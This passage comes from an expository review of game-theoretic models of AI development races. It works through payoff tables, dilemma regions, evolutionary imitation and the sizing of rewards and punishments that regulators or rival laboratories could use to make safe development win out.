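# Rewards and Punishments for Safe Development in AI Races: Design and Cost

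## The race model and the kinds of incentive

In an AI race, developers compete to reach a valuable capability, and the first to reach it takes most of the gain. Meeting safety requirements costs money and slows developers down, so each has a reason to skip them, even when all would be better off if nobody did. A government, an international body or a competitor can try to change this by rewarding developers who keep to agreed precautions or punishing those who do not.

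The size of an incentive is hard to set. If it is well below what a developer gains by cutting corners, it changes almost nothing, and the provider may still have spent the money. Going far above that gain wastes part of the budget, and a heavy punishment can also stop fast work that was worth its risk. A designer therefore needs a model of the race to estimate the gain.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which teams trade safety for a better chance of finishing first, and the winner's level of safety determines the probability of disaster. At the Nash equilibrium, where no team gains by changing only its own choice, the danger was lowest when no team knew any team's capabilities, including its own. The danger rose with enmity between teams and, in most cases, with the number of teams. Much of the later work on rewards and punishments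 builds instead on the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which the race takes place in rounds.

### Two developers, step by step

In the simplest version, two developers race over W rounds. In each round, a developer either follows the safety precautions or skips them. A safe developer pays a cost c in every round and advances at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances at a speed s greater than 1. The safe developer therefore finishes in W rounds and the unsafe one in W/s. If W is 100 and s is 1.5, the unsafe developer finishes in about 67 rounds.

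In each round, the two developers split a market benefit b from products built along the way, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish also wins a prize B, which is much larger than b. If both finish together, they share B.

These gains come with a setback risk, p_r, which is the probability that a developer who skips precautions in every round loses everything it has earned. The risk is proportional to how often the developer skips them, so skipping them in half the rounds halves the risk.

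The first paper treats the number of rounds, W, as fixed. A follow-up on incentives, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), makes the length uncertain. After each round, the race continues with probability ω, so its expected length is W = 1/(1 − ω). For example, ω = 0.99 gives an expected 100 rounds. The follow-up also drops the chance in each round that unsafe conduct is discovered and that round's income is lost. This leaves a small table of payoffs for one round.

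| Payoff in one round | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Unsafe developer | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

Two safe developers split the market evenly, and each pays c for its precautions. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe developer pays c and gets the smaller share of the market because its rival is faster, while the unsafe developer gets the larger share and pays nothing. Two unsafe developers split the market evenly and pay nothing.

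With values that appear in both papers (b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5), a safe developer earns 1 in a single round against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. Within a single round, then, both developers earn more if both skip the precautions than if both take them. Safety can benefit the developers themselves only by reducing the risk of a setback, which affects payoffs only over the full race.

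The second table covers the full race, for developers who are either always safe or always unsafe. Its entries are averages per round.

| Average payoff per round | Against an always-safe rival | Against an always-unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + b/2) |

Two always-safe developers finish together, so each receives half the prize, spread over W rounds, on top of its ordinary income from each round. An always-safe developer loses to an always-unsafe one and receives only that ordinary income. The unsafe winner takes the whole prize in W/s rounds instead of W, so the prize is worth sB/W per round to it. It keeps this only if no setback occurs, hence the factor 1 − p_r. Two always-unsafe developers also finish early and share the prize, and each faces the same risk of losing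 it all.

Numbers make the problem easier to see. Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds. With a setback risk of 0.6 the payoffs come to:

| Average payoff per round | Against an always-safe rival | Against an always-unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | 61.0 | 30.8 |

Each developer earns 51 if both are safe and about 31 if both are unsafe. But whatever its rival does, a developer earns more by being unsafe, about 10 more against a safe rival and about 30 more against an unsafe one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it lies in the dilemma region, the only one of the model's three regions where an incentive for safety is needed.

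With the same numbers, an incentive can be too small to change behavior, or it can enforce safety that leaves developers worse off. Suppose a government refunds the full cost of safety. That cost is only 1 per round, while the prize is worth 100 per round to a safe developer that wins it alone. The refund lifts the safe payoff against a safe rival from 51 to 52, but unsafe development still earns 61. Now suppose the setback risk is really 0.1. Two unsafe developers then earn about 69 each, against 51 for two safe ones. A punishment strong enough to make both safe would lower each developer's payoff by about 18 per round, which this literature calls over-regulation.

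All of this holds for a short race, in which the prize per round is much larger than the market benefit. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth 0.01 per round, so market income and the cost of safety determine the outcome instead.

The model assumes that nobody gets the prize when an unsafe winner suffers a setback, since the safe rival's payoff contains no term for inheriting it. This fits an accident that ruins the technology for everyone, but fits less well if the accident stops only the firm responsible. If the safe developer collected the prize in those cases, its payoff against an unsafe rival would rise from 0.6 to about 61 with the numbers above. That is twice what it would earn by also being unsafe, so the race would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

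The other assumption is that only the developers' losses count, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. They also tested a version in which the safe rival loses some or all of its earnings after a setback, and for short races this did not move the boundaries between the regions. Neither version includes harm to people outside the race. A finding that fast development is "better for everyone" therefore means better for the developers, and for a designer who expects accidents to hurt the public, the model's case for safety is a lower bound.

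### How imitation predicts behaviour

The payoff table alone does not determine what developers will do, so the race model also uses evolutionary game theory. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) traces the field to John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 study of contests between animals. In biology, a strategy spreads because its carriers have more offspring, while in the social version it spreads because others copy whoever is doing well, and nobody needs to work out an optimal plan.

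The procedure starts with a population of developers, 100 in most of the calculations, each using one strategy. Each developer's success is its average payoff over races against the rest of the population. Then one developer, A, compares itself with another, B, and copies B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

where f_A and f_B are their payoffs and β is the selection intensity. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, whatever the payoffs. As β grows, A becomes almost certain to copy B if B earns more and almost certain not to if B earns less.

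Selection intensity can be interpreted only relative to the payoffs. The first race paper mostly uses 0.1 and the follow-up mostly 0.01. A safe developer earning 51 that compares itself with an unsafe one earning 61 will switch with probability 0.73 at the first value and 0.52 at the second. Even the weaker bias adds up over many comparisons in a large population. Duong and Han (2021) point out in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* that an incentive of any strength makes little difference when selection is so weak that imitation is nearly random. Under strong selection, a small guaranteed advantage for the desired behaviour is enough.

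Imitation alone would stop once everyone behaved alike, because there would be nothing new to copy. The papers therefore also let developers occasionally try another strategy at random. They assume these experiments are so rare that each one either dies out or spreads to the whole population before the next begins. The population then contains at most two strategies at any moment, and the calculation only needs the probability that a single experimenter's strategy spreads to everyone else. With purely random imitation, this probability is one in 100 for a population of 100. Comparing the probabilities of a switch from safe to unsafe and from unsafe to safe gives the share of time the population spends in each state over the long run. The papers report the share spent in the unsafe state as the frequency of unsafe behaviour.

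In large populations, a simpler test shows which of two strategies is favoured. A strategy is risk-dominant over another if it earns more on average against an even mixture of the two. If a single developer tries the risk-dominant strategy, it is more likely to take over the population than the other strategy would be if introduced the same way. In the example, an always-safe developer facing an even mixture earns 25.8 (the average of 51 and 0.6), while an always-unsafe developer earns 45.9 (the average of 61 and 30.8). Unsafe development is therefore risk-dominant by a wide margin, and the population drifts towards it, although each developer earns less when all are unsafe (30.8) than when all are safe (51).

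It is unclear whether this method suits the development of advanced AI. One advantage is that developers need not know the setback risk or agree on the rules of the game. They only have to notice that a rival who cuts corners is pulling ahead. Han and colleagues also argue that theoretical models are necessary because data describing the race are scarce.

The model assumes a population of 100 that meets at random in pairs, whereas a handful of laboratories can monitor specific rivals, plan several moves ahead, and negotiate. The model also assumes that players imitate the successful, which requires many races with visible results. A laboratory cannot profit from copying the winner once the prize has been won. It can copy a rival that is making progress during the race, but progress is a noisier signal than the final result and does not reflect setbacks that have not yet happened.

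Some of these doubts come from within the field. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) observe that evolutionary models track only actions and payoffs and largely ignore the reasoning that produces behaviour. They add that existing models of AI development concentrate on winner-takes-all races, although open and proprietary AI models can coexist and serve different markets. They also note that this work neglects how users' trust affects the pace of development.

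Whether the choice of method matters depends on the setback risk. At a risk of 0.6, unsafe development earns more whatever the rival does, so two rational planners in a single race would choose it, as would a population of a hundred imitators. At 0.7, the two methods can give different answers. An unsafe developer facing a safe rival earns about 46, less than the 51 from staying safe, but against an unsafe rival it earns 23, compared with 0.6 from staying safe. Each side therefore does best by matching the other. The evolutionary calculation still predicts unsafe development, because that remains risk-dominant, but two laboratories that could verify each other's conduct might keep to safe development without any payment. For a small group of laboratories, the evolutionary prediction is probably best read as what happens when trust and communication fail.

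### The games behind the cost results

Most of the theorems about the cost of incentives concern two simpler games. In the donation game, each of two players decides whether to help the other. Helping costs the helper c and gives the other player a larger amount, b. (These are unrelated to the market benefit and safety cost in the race.) If c is 1 and b is 3, two helpers earn 2 each and two refusers earn nothing. If only one player helps, the helper loses 1 and the refuser earns 3. A player therefore earns 1 more by refusing, whatever the other player does.

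The public goods game extends this to a group of n players. Each player decides whether to contribute to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor r, which is greater than 1 but smaller than n, and then split equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. In a group of five with r = 3, a player who contributes one unit gets 0.6 back from it and so loses 0.4, although the group as a whole receives 3.

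In both games the payoff gap, the extra that a player earns by defecting, stays the same however many others cooperate. Duong and Han prove this for finite populations, where the gap in the donation game is c + b/(N − 1), with N the number of players. The constant gap makes exact results possible, because an incentive large enough to close it for one mix of cooperators and defectors also closes it for every other mix, from a single cooperator to a single defector.

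In a race, the payoff gap between safe and unsafe play is not constant. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2025) gives a test for any game with two players and two strategies. The gap is constant only if the payoff when both cooperate plus the payoff when both defect equals the sum of what a cooperator and a defector earn against each other. In the race example these totals are 81.8 and about 61.6, and the gap was about 10 against a safe rival and 30 against an unsafe one. An incentive worth 15 would therefore be ample to keep a safe population safe but far too small to convert an unsafe one. For this wider class of games, Duong and colleagues could derive costs exactly only in limiting cases, where selection is very weak or, for some of the games, very strong, and relied on simulation for the rest.

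The donation and public goods games also have no prize or speed, so a player who refuses to contribute does not reach a goal first. They suit problems such as climate action, where parties are unwilling to bear a cost for a shared target. In an AI race, the problem is that one party gets ahead of the rest, and this changes how incentives work. According to Han and colleagues' paper on incentives, punishment promotes cooperation in social dilemmas only when it costs little relative to the harm it does, whereas in a race strong punishment can improve safety even when it is highly inefficient. Designers can start from cost results proved for the simpler games, but they need to check that those results hold in a race before relying on them.

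### Kinds of incentive

Incentives differ in their sign, in who provides them and in the form they take. A reward raises a compliant developer's payoff by an amount θ, and a punishment lowers a violator's payoff by θ. This θ measures the effect on the developer's payoff, which need not equal what the provider spends.

The provider may be an institution, an outside body with a budget. Duong and Han mention the United Nations and the European Union. In their notation, an institution spends θ/a to deliver a reward of θ, where a is the efficiency of the reward. With an efficiency of 2, raising a developer's payoff by 30 costs the institution 15. Punishment has its own efficiency, which may differ from that of reward.

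The alternative is a peer incentive, in which one competitor rewards or punishes another at a loss to itself. In the version that Han and colleagues study, a safe developer that sees its rival skip precautions slows the rival down from the next round on, but loses some of its own speed. A developer can also reward a safe rival by speeding it up, and this too slows the developer that gives the reward.

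An incentive can consist of money, speed or access to things that a developer needs. There are examples of all three, some closer to AI than others.

| Currency | Punishment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Fines under the European Union's AI Act (institution) | Grants for AI safety research (institution) |
| Speed | A clinical hold, by which the US drug regulator stops a trial (institution) | A priority review voucher, which shortens that regulator's review of a later drug (institution) |
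| Access | Refusing to share or collaborate with a firm that ignores safety (peer) | Lending knowledge or staff to a safety-conscious firm (peer) |

Several of the researchers who developed the race model were supported by the second kind of money, a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Such a grant pays for safety research whether or not a racing developer complies, so it is a reward only in a loose sense. The drug examples come from an industry that Han and colleagues count among the comparable races, since a firm there can also gain by cutting corners in its trials. However, the voucher goes to firms that develop treatments for certain neglected diseases, not to firms with careful trials. It shows that a regulator can reward firms with faster review, but it has not been tested as a reward for safety.

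Han and colleagues suggest the conduct in both peer entries, along with reporting a rival's misconduct to the authorities or the press. Reporting is partly a peer incentive and partly an institutional one, because a competitor does the work of collecting evidence and an institution imposes the penalty. Han and colleagues also note that a developer may slow a rival for worse reasons, for instance by a cyber-attack to get ahead, and they leave such cases out of the model.

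The form an incentive takes matters more in a race than in the simpler games. Access matters because it changes a developer's income or speed, and in a short race speed has a much larger effect. In the example above, the market benefit and the safety cost together change a developer's payoff by a few units per round, while speed decides who receives a prize worth 100 or more. A money incentive has to be large relative to that prize to have any effect. An incentive that makes the unsafe developer lose its lead takes away the prize, which is why the follow-up paper uses only rewards and punishments that change speed.

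## Deciding whether the race needs an incentive

An incentive for safe development is worth providing only if developers would otherwise skip precautions and would all do better if everyone took them. When accidents are rare, developers may do better by all developing fast, and when accidents are frequent, they may take precautions without an incentive. In the race model, the dilemma region, where both conditions hold, lies between these two cases, and the payoff table for the full race gives its boundaries.

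### The boundaries in a short race

In a short race, the market benefit and the cost of safety are small compared with the prize, so the calculation can leave them out. Measured in units of B/(2W), which is half the prize divided by the number of rounds in a safe race, the payoffs then depend only on the speed advantage and the setback risk.

| Payoff in a short race | Against an always-safe rival | Against an always-unsafe rival |
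|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | 2s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r) |

Two safe developers earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn s(1 − p_r) each. Safe development is therefore better for the developers as a group when 1 > s(1 − p_r), which rearranges to

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Imitation depends on a different comparison. It favours safe development when that strategy is risk-dominant, so the first row of the table must add up to more than the second: 1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p_r) + s(1 − p_r), or

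p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With a speed advantage of 1.5, the boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, unsafe development is better for the racers, and imitation leads to it. Above 0.78, safe development is better and prevails without an incentive. The dilemma region lies between the two boundaries, and Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator needs to intervene only there. Restoring the market benefit and the safety cost, at the values in the earlier example, moves the lower boundary to 0.34 and leaves the upper one at 0.78.

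| Speed advantage (s) | Dilemma region starts at | Dilemma region ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The region is widest when skipping precautions makes developers only slightly faster. A developer that is 10% faster still takes the whole prize from a safe rival, but two developers that are both 10% faster gain little as a pair. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a race is harmless just because precautions slow developers only slightly.

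The dilemma region is easier to deal with at its high-risk end. Against a safe rival, unsafe development has a higher payoff than safe development only if 2s(1 − p_r) > 1, which at s = 1.5 means a risk below 0.67. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a developer that was sure its rival would be safe would choose to be safe too, so an incentive mostly has to overcome mistrust. At lower risks, the incentive has to outweigh a real gain from cutting corners.

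The lower boundary also depends on averaging payoffs per round, which makes winning the same prize in 67 rounds instead of 100 count as earning 1.5 times as much. This is reasonable if a developer can immediately start another race of equal value. If the prize can be won only once, two unsafe developers still share the same B, but they get it sooner and with some chance of losing it. Ignoring any benefit from getting it sooner, safe development is then better for the pair at every positive risk, and the dilemma region runs from 0 to 0.67 whatever the speed advantage. The race to a single decisive capability seems closer to this second case, so the lower boundary of 0.33 probably overstates how much risk the racers should accept.

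### When the race is long

In a long race, only market income and the safety cost matter. With a market benefit of 4 and a safety cost of 1, two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p_r) each, where p_r is the risk. The pair is better off being safe only when p_r is above 0.5. The speed advantage doesn't affect this threshold, because two equally fast developers split the market evenly at any speed.

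Whether safe development spreads by imitation depends on whether developers react to each other. If some are always safe and the rest always unsafe, safety spreads only when the risk is above 0.64. Between 0.5 and 0.64, they face an ordinary dilemma, in which they end up unsafe although they would earn more if all were safe. Han and colleagues add a third kind of developer, which starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. In a short race this makes no difference, because an unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round and keeps its lead until it wins the prize. In a long race one bad round barely affects earnings, and imitation favors conditional safety over unsafe development at any risk above 0.25. Developers can therefore end up safe between 0.25 and 0.5, where they would earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in that range.

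That recommendation depends on a doubtful entry in the payoff table. A conditionally safe developer facing an always-unsafe rival skips precautions in every round after the first, yet its setback risk in the table is zero. If it ran the same risk as its rival, its boundary would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and the excess caution would disappear. The payoff difference is also small. At a risk of 0.4, two unsafe developers earn 1.2 per round, compared with 1 for two safe ones, while the differences in the short race are in the tens per round.

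Whether a race counts as long depends on how the prize per round compares with ordinary income per round. Calendar time matters only through its effect on that ratio. With a prize of 10,000 and a market benefit of 4 per round, the two are equal at 2,500 rounds. The type of race also determines which penalties have any effect. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of being caught in each unsafe round and losing that round's income. This penalty lowers the collective boundary from 0.5 to 0.33 in a long race but changes almost nothing in a short one.

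### Whose losses count

Over-regulation means suppressing fast development that would have given everyone a higher payoff. It can come from a regulator or from competitors punishing each other. The possible loss is large in the model. Han and colleagues find that social welfare, measured only by the developers' payoffs, is highest when the risk of a setback is low and the speed advantage is high, which is where enforcing safety would do the most damage.

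The version of the short race in which a safe rival shares the loss gave the same boundaries because that rival has already missed the prize and has little else to lose. But harm to people outside the race can outweigh the gain from unsafe development. With a speed advantage of 1.5 and a setback risk of 0.2, unsafe development yields 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, against 1 for safe development, so enforcing safety would reduce each developer's payoff by 0.2. If each accident also harms outsiders by an amount h, in the same unit, the expected harm is 0.2h per developer, which exceeds the gain once h is above 1. With a prize of 10,000 and a race that would take 100 safe rounds, an h of 1 is a loss of about 3,300 per accident, a third of the prize.

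In general, safety becomes better for developers and outsiders together when

p_r > (s − 1)/(s + h).

At s = 1.5, the lower risk boundary is 0.33 with no outside harm (h = 0), 0.20 when h is 1, 0.04 when h is 10 and 0.005 when h is 100. The upper boundary stays at 0.78 because developers copy whoever earns most, and outsiders' losses do not affect those earnings. Counting outside harm therefore extends the region that needs an incentive to lower risks, possibly to almost every positive risk below 0.78.

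The correction can also go the other way, because outsiders may gain from getting the technology early. Han and colleagues include vaccine development among the comparable races, where patients benefit from each month saved. The h in the formula is therefore the harm an accident does to outsiders minus their gains from speed, expressed per accident. A claim that a rule is over-regulation is incomplete unless it is clear whose gains and losses are included.

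### The contest for the prize and the shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) drops the assumption that an accident hurts only the laboratory that causes it, and instead assumes that a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all of them. Each laboratory then has two reasons to go too fast. It wants the commercial prize that only one laboratory will win, and it bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds.

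In the model, three laboratories each choose a fixed share of their computing power for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. The model covers development from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up, so a slower laboratory reaches each capability level with more safety knowledge but also spends longer at that level.

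Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a laboratory accepted it. Under a common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, the delay must cut the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) by 0.25 percentage points, which matches the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory bears only a third of the danger it adds, so its threshold triples to 0.75 points. A month's delay also worsens its odds of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5 points. Its total threshold is about 8.3 points, or 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

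| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length in months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each bears all the danger it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
| The contest ends, but each bears only a third of the danger it adds | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 91% of that reduction (63 points) if it comes first, but only 39% if the laboratories already have to bear all the danger they add. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives three times the relative weight to every private gain from speed, including its better odds of winning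 the prize.

Gan warns that these figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, so much of the contest's importance follows from the assumption. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's part falls to 69% when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second, an average of 44%. If that probability is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces the assumed half, because impatience and the danger that laboratories don't bear themselves already push them above it.

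Which cause a designer would tackle first depends on the level of risk. At 75%, ending the contest closes 91% of the gap on its own, while making laboratories bear the full danger closes 61% on its own. At 25%, the figures are 69% and 80%, so liability for harm looks relatively better when catastrophe is less likely. In both scenarios, laboratories race faster than they would jointly choose, and this finding is more secure than any particular split between the causes.

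Gan also describes a way to remove both causes without paying anyone. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each laboratory's research would advance the frontier for all of them. In the model, the laboratories would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publication would be delayed, some research would stay private, and foreign rivals would also read the findings, so this is more a benchmark than a proposal.

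Even 69 months is the best pace only for the laboratories. Gan leaves out the losses a catastrophe would cause everyone else and the benefits customers would get from earlier progress.

### When rivals restrain each other

A race can have a dilemma and still need no outside incentive, if each developer slows down for fear of what its rival would do otherwise. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when this is possible. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g below 1. Whenever the leading firm is beyond the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

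Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. They can keep pace with the threshold and face no risk, or race ahead of it. Define the hazard as the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, rising danger. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is below that figure, both firms are better off racing, and no threat can keep them at the threshold. When it is above, both prefer to keep pace, and doing so can be an equilibrium without an outside incentive. Racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, because a firm whose rival races regardless gives up too much by slowing alone.

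With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, each firm gets 0.40 per unit of its initial profit from permanent restraint and 0.345 from permanent racing. Both firms would gain from restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. In an example with the same values, a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing.

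To sustain restraint, each firm can keep pace with the threshold as long as the other does, and threaten to race forever after any departure. Fudenberg and Koh show that, where racing is still an equilibrium, this threat works exactly when both firms prefer lasting restraint to lasting racing. So if each can see what the other is doing, they can sustain restraint whenever both want it. An outside body might only need to help them settle on restraint, the better of the two equilibria.

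This result is much more hopeful than the one for Han and colleagues' short race, where copying an unsafe rival achieved nothing. Their race has an end, and a small early lead secures the whole prize, so retaliation comes too late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep earning profits over time, so a firm that breaks away also bears the consequences of the race it starts. Which model fits better depends on whether rivals could still catch up with the first developer to reach a decisive capability.

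The threat is weaker when firms can hide their work. Suppose a firm's new capabilities become visible only when it deploys them, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead throughout that delay and keep it even after the rival responds. When the hazard is between the two cut-offs and never exceeds the upper one, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. With the values above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest delay that still allows restraint is about 0.61 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.6, it falls to 0.09. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators track internal progress, which would shorten the delay. Where restraint fails because the delay is too long, paying for evaluators may be cheaper than paying firms to be safe.

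Above the upper cut-off, the firms hold back however long the delay is. Faster progress on safety also helps by lowering the cut-offs, which fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2 when g is 0.9. But the model assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Restraint also fails if capabilities start far beyond the threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would then mean giving up too much growth and facing too much danger in the meantime, so the firms race.

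### Choosing without knowing the risk

All these tests depend on a figure for the danger, and nobody has a reliable one. Han and colleagues refer to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is well developed and widely used. A designer who has to act before then can at least compare the consequences of being wrong. The table uses the short race from the earlier example, with a speed advantage of 1.5. It leaves out the provider's spending and any effect on outsiders.

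| True setback risk | Average payoff with no incentive | Average payoff with an effective incentive | Cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 | 51 | 18, from intervening |
| 0.2 | 62 | 51 | 11, from intervening |
| 0.6 | 31 | 51 | 20, from doing nothing |
| 0.75 | 19 | 51 | 32, from doing nothing |
| 0.9 | about 51 | 51 | Only the money spent |

If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6, the two mistakes nearly cancel out. Doing nothing yields an average of 50, and the incentive yields 51. The payoff from unsafe development falls linearly as the risk rises, so only the average risk matters if every plausible risk is below 0.78. The incentive is worthwhile when that average exceeds 0.34 and the gain covers the provider's costs.

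This balance no longer holds when accidents harm outsiders. If each accident does harm to outsiders equal to ten times a safe developer's average earnings, doing nothing is a mistake at both risks, and it loses about 33 when the true risk is 0.1 and 326 when it is 0.6. A designer who thinks accidents could seriously hurt the public therefore has good reason to intervene even if the risk is probably low. The argument is weaker when accidents harm only the firm, and the loss from needless delay then deserves as much attention as the loss from accidents.

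The form of a rule also determines who suffers if the designer guesses wrong. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a regulator who does not know how productive safety research will be. Rules that fix the shares of computing power keep development on schedule but let the danger vary, while a ceiling on the monthly danger lets the delay vary. In a scenario with the same 18-month starting point, meeting the ceiling takes at least 17 months of safety research, even with all computing power devoted to it. If a rival's progress limits total development time to 30 months, the regulator can promise to meet both the ceiling and the deadline only if research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. Even that may not be enough, because development also needs computing power.

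Here too, precaution reduces the value customers get from AI services. One policy puts safety research first and then follows the full-speed path as the supply of computing power grows. At the lowest research productivity for which this policy can meet both of its guarantees, it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two. If research proves as productive as the scenario assumes, the version of the policy with the smallest loss reduces the five-year value by 4.1%. The ceiling is also harder for the regulator to administer than fixed shares, because outside assessors must estimate the danger itself, whereas fixed shares require only an account of how each laboratory uses its computing power.

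## Working out how large the incentive must be

An incentive makes safe development the better choice only if it exceeds the payoff gap, the extra amount a developer earns by skipping precautions. If unsafe development earns 61 and safe development earns 51, a reward of 9 for safe development is too small to change the developer's choice, but a reward of 11 is enough. A punishment of 11 for unsafe development has the same effect, because the choice depends only on the difference between the two payoffs.

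The cost of the precautions appears in a developer's budget, but it is a poor guide to how large the incentive must be. In the long race described earlier, refunding that cost would be more than enough, because the gap in the dilemma region is at most 0.4 per round and the precautions cost 1. In a short race, the same refund covers only a small part of the gap.

### What makes up the gap

In the running example, with a setback risk of 0.6, Han and colleagues' payoff table gives the following change when a developer switches from safe to unsafe.

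| Change in average payoff per round | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of the prize | +10.0 | +30.0 |
| Expected market income | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Safety cost saved | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Payoff gap | 10.0 | 30.2 |

A violator facing a safe rival gives up half the prize, worth 50 per round, for a 40% chance of keeping a whole prize worth 150 per round, or 60 on average. A safe developer facing an unsafe rival has no chance of the prize, so switching to unsafe development raises its expected prize by 30. Expected market income falls in both cases because a setback would wipe it out. This loss nearly cancels the saving on precautions, so almost all of the difference in payoff between safe and unsafe development comes from the prize.

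The gap narrows steadily as more of the other developers become safe.

| Share of the other developers that are safe | Payoff gap |
|---|---|
| None | 30.2 |
| A quarter | 25.1 |
| Half | 20.1 |
| Three quarters | 15.0 |
| All | 10.0 |

Safe development becomes risk-dominant once the incentive exceeds 20.1, the payoff advantage of unsafe development when developers are evenly split between the two. An incentive slightly above 10 is enough to keep a fully compliant population safe, but persuading the first developer to comply takes more than 30. An incentive of 15 therefore works only if about three quarters or more of developers already comply.

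A designer can therefore start above 30 and lower the incentive as compliance spreads, provided it never falls below 10 and can rise again if compliance slips. With only two laboratories, the amount can depend on what the rival does. Each would receive a little over 10 while its rival is safe and a little over 30 if its rival is not. The larger sum protects a laboratory that complies alone, and the provider never has to pay it if both are safe.

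### When the setback risk is unknown

The gap is sensitive to the setback risk, which is hard to estimate. At a speed advantage of 1.5, the incentive needed for risk dominance falls from about 50 at the lowest setback risk in the dilemma region to almost nothing at the highest.

| Setback risk | Gap against a safe rival | Gap against an unsafe rival | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 49.6 | 50.2 | 49.9 |
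| 0.4 | 40.4 | 45.6 | 43.0 |
| 0.5 | 25.2 | 37.9 | 31.6 |
| 0.6 | 10.0 | 30.2 | 20.1 |
| 0.7 | −5.3 | 22.5 | 8.6 |

An error of 0.1 in the risk estimate changes the required incentive by more than 11. At a risk of 0.6, increasing the speed advantage from 1.5 to 2 raises the average gap from 20 to 35.

There is nevertheless an upper limit that depends on neither figure. Leaving out market income and the safety cost, the gaps in a short race are

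B/(2W) × (2s(1 − p_r) − 1) against a safe rival, and

B/(2W) × s(1 − p_r) against an unsafe one.

The dilemma region begins where s(1 − p_r) equals 1. At that point both gaps equal B/(2W), which is half the prize divided by the length of a safe race. Both are smaller inside the region and larger at lower risks. An incentive of B/(2W), or 50 in the example, would therefore make safe development the better choice for each developer throughout the dilemma region, but developers would still race where racing is better for them all. A designer needs to know the value of the prize and the length of a safe race to set this incentive, but not the risk or the speed advantage.

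But an incentive of 50 is much more than necessary at higher risks, and too little if the designer wants safety at low risks to protect people outside the race. At a risk of 0.1, the gap is 86 against a safe rival and 69 against an unsafe one, so a fine of 50 would take money from developers without slowing them down.

### A margin for imperfect imitation

Closing the gap exactly would leave developers indifferent between the two strategies, and they would spend about half their time in each. Duong and Han calculate how much more an institution must provide to reach a chosen level of cooperation. For the donation and public goods games, the smallest sufficient incentive is

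θ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / ((N − 1)β) − δ.

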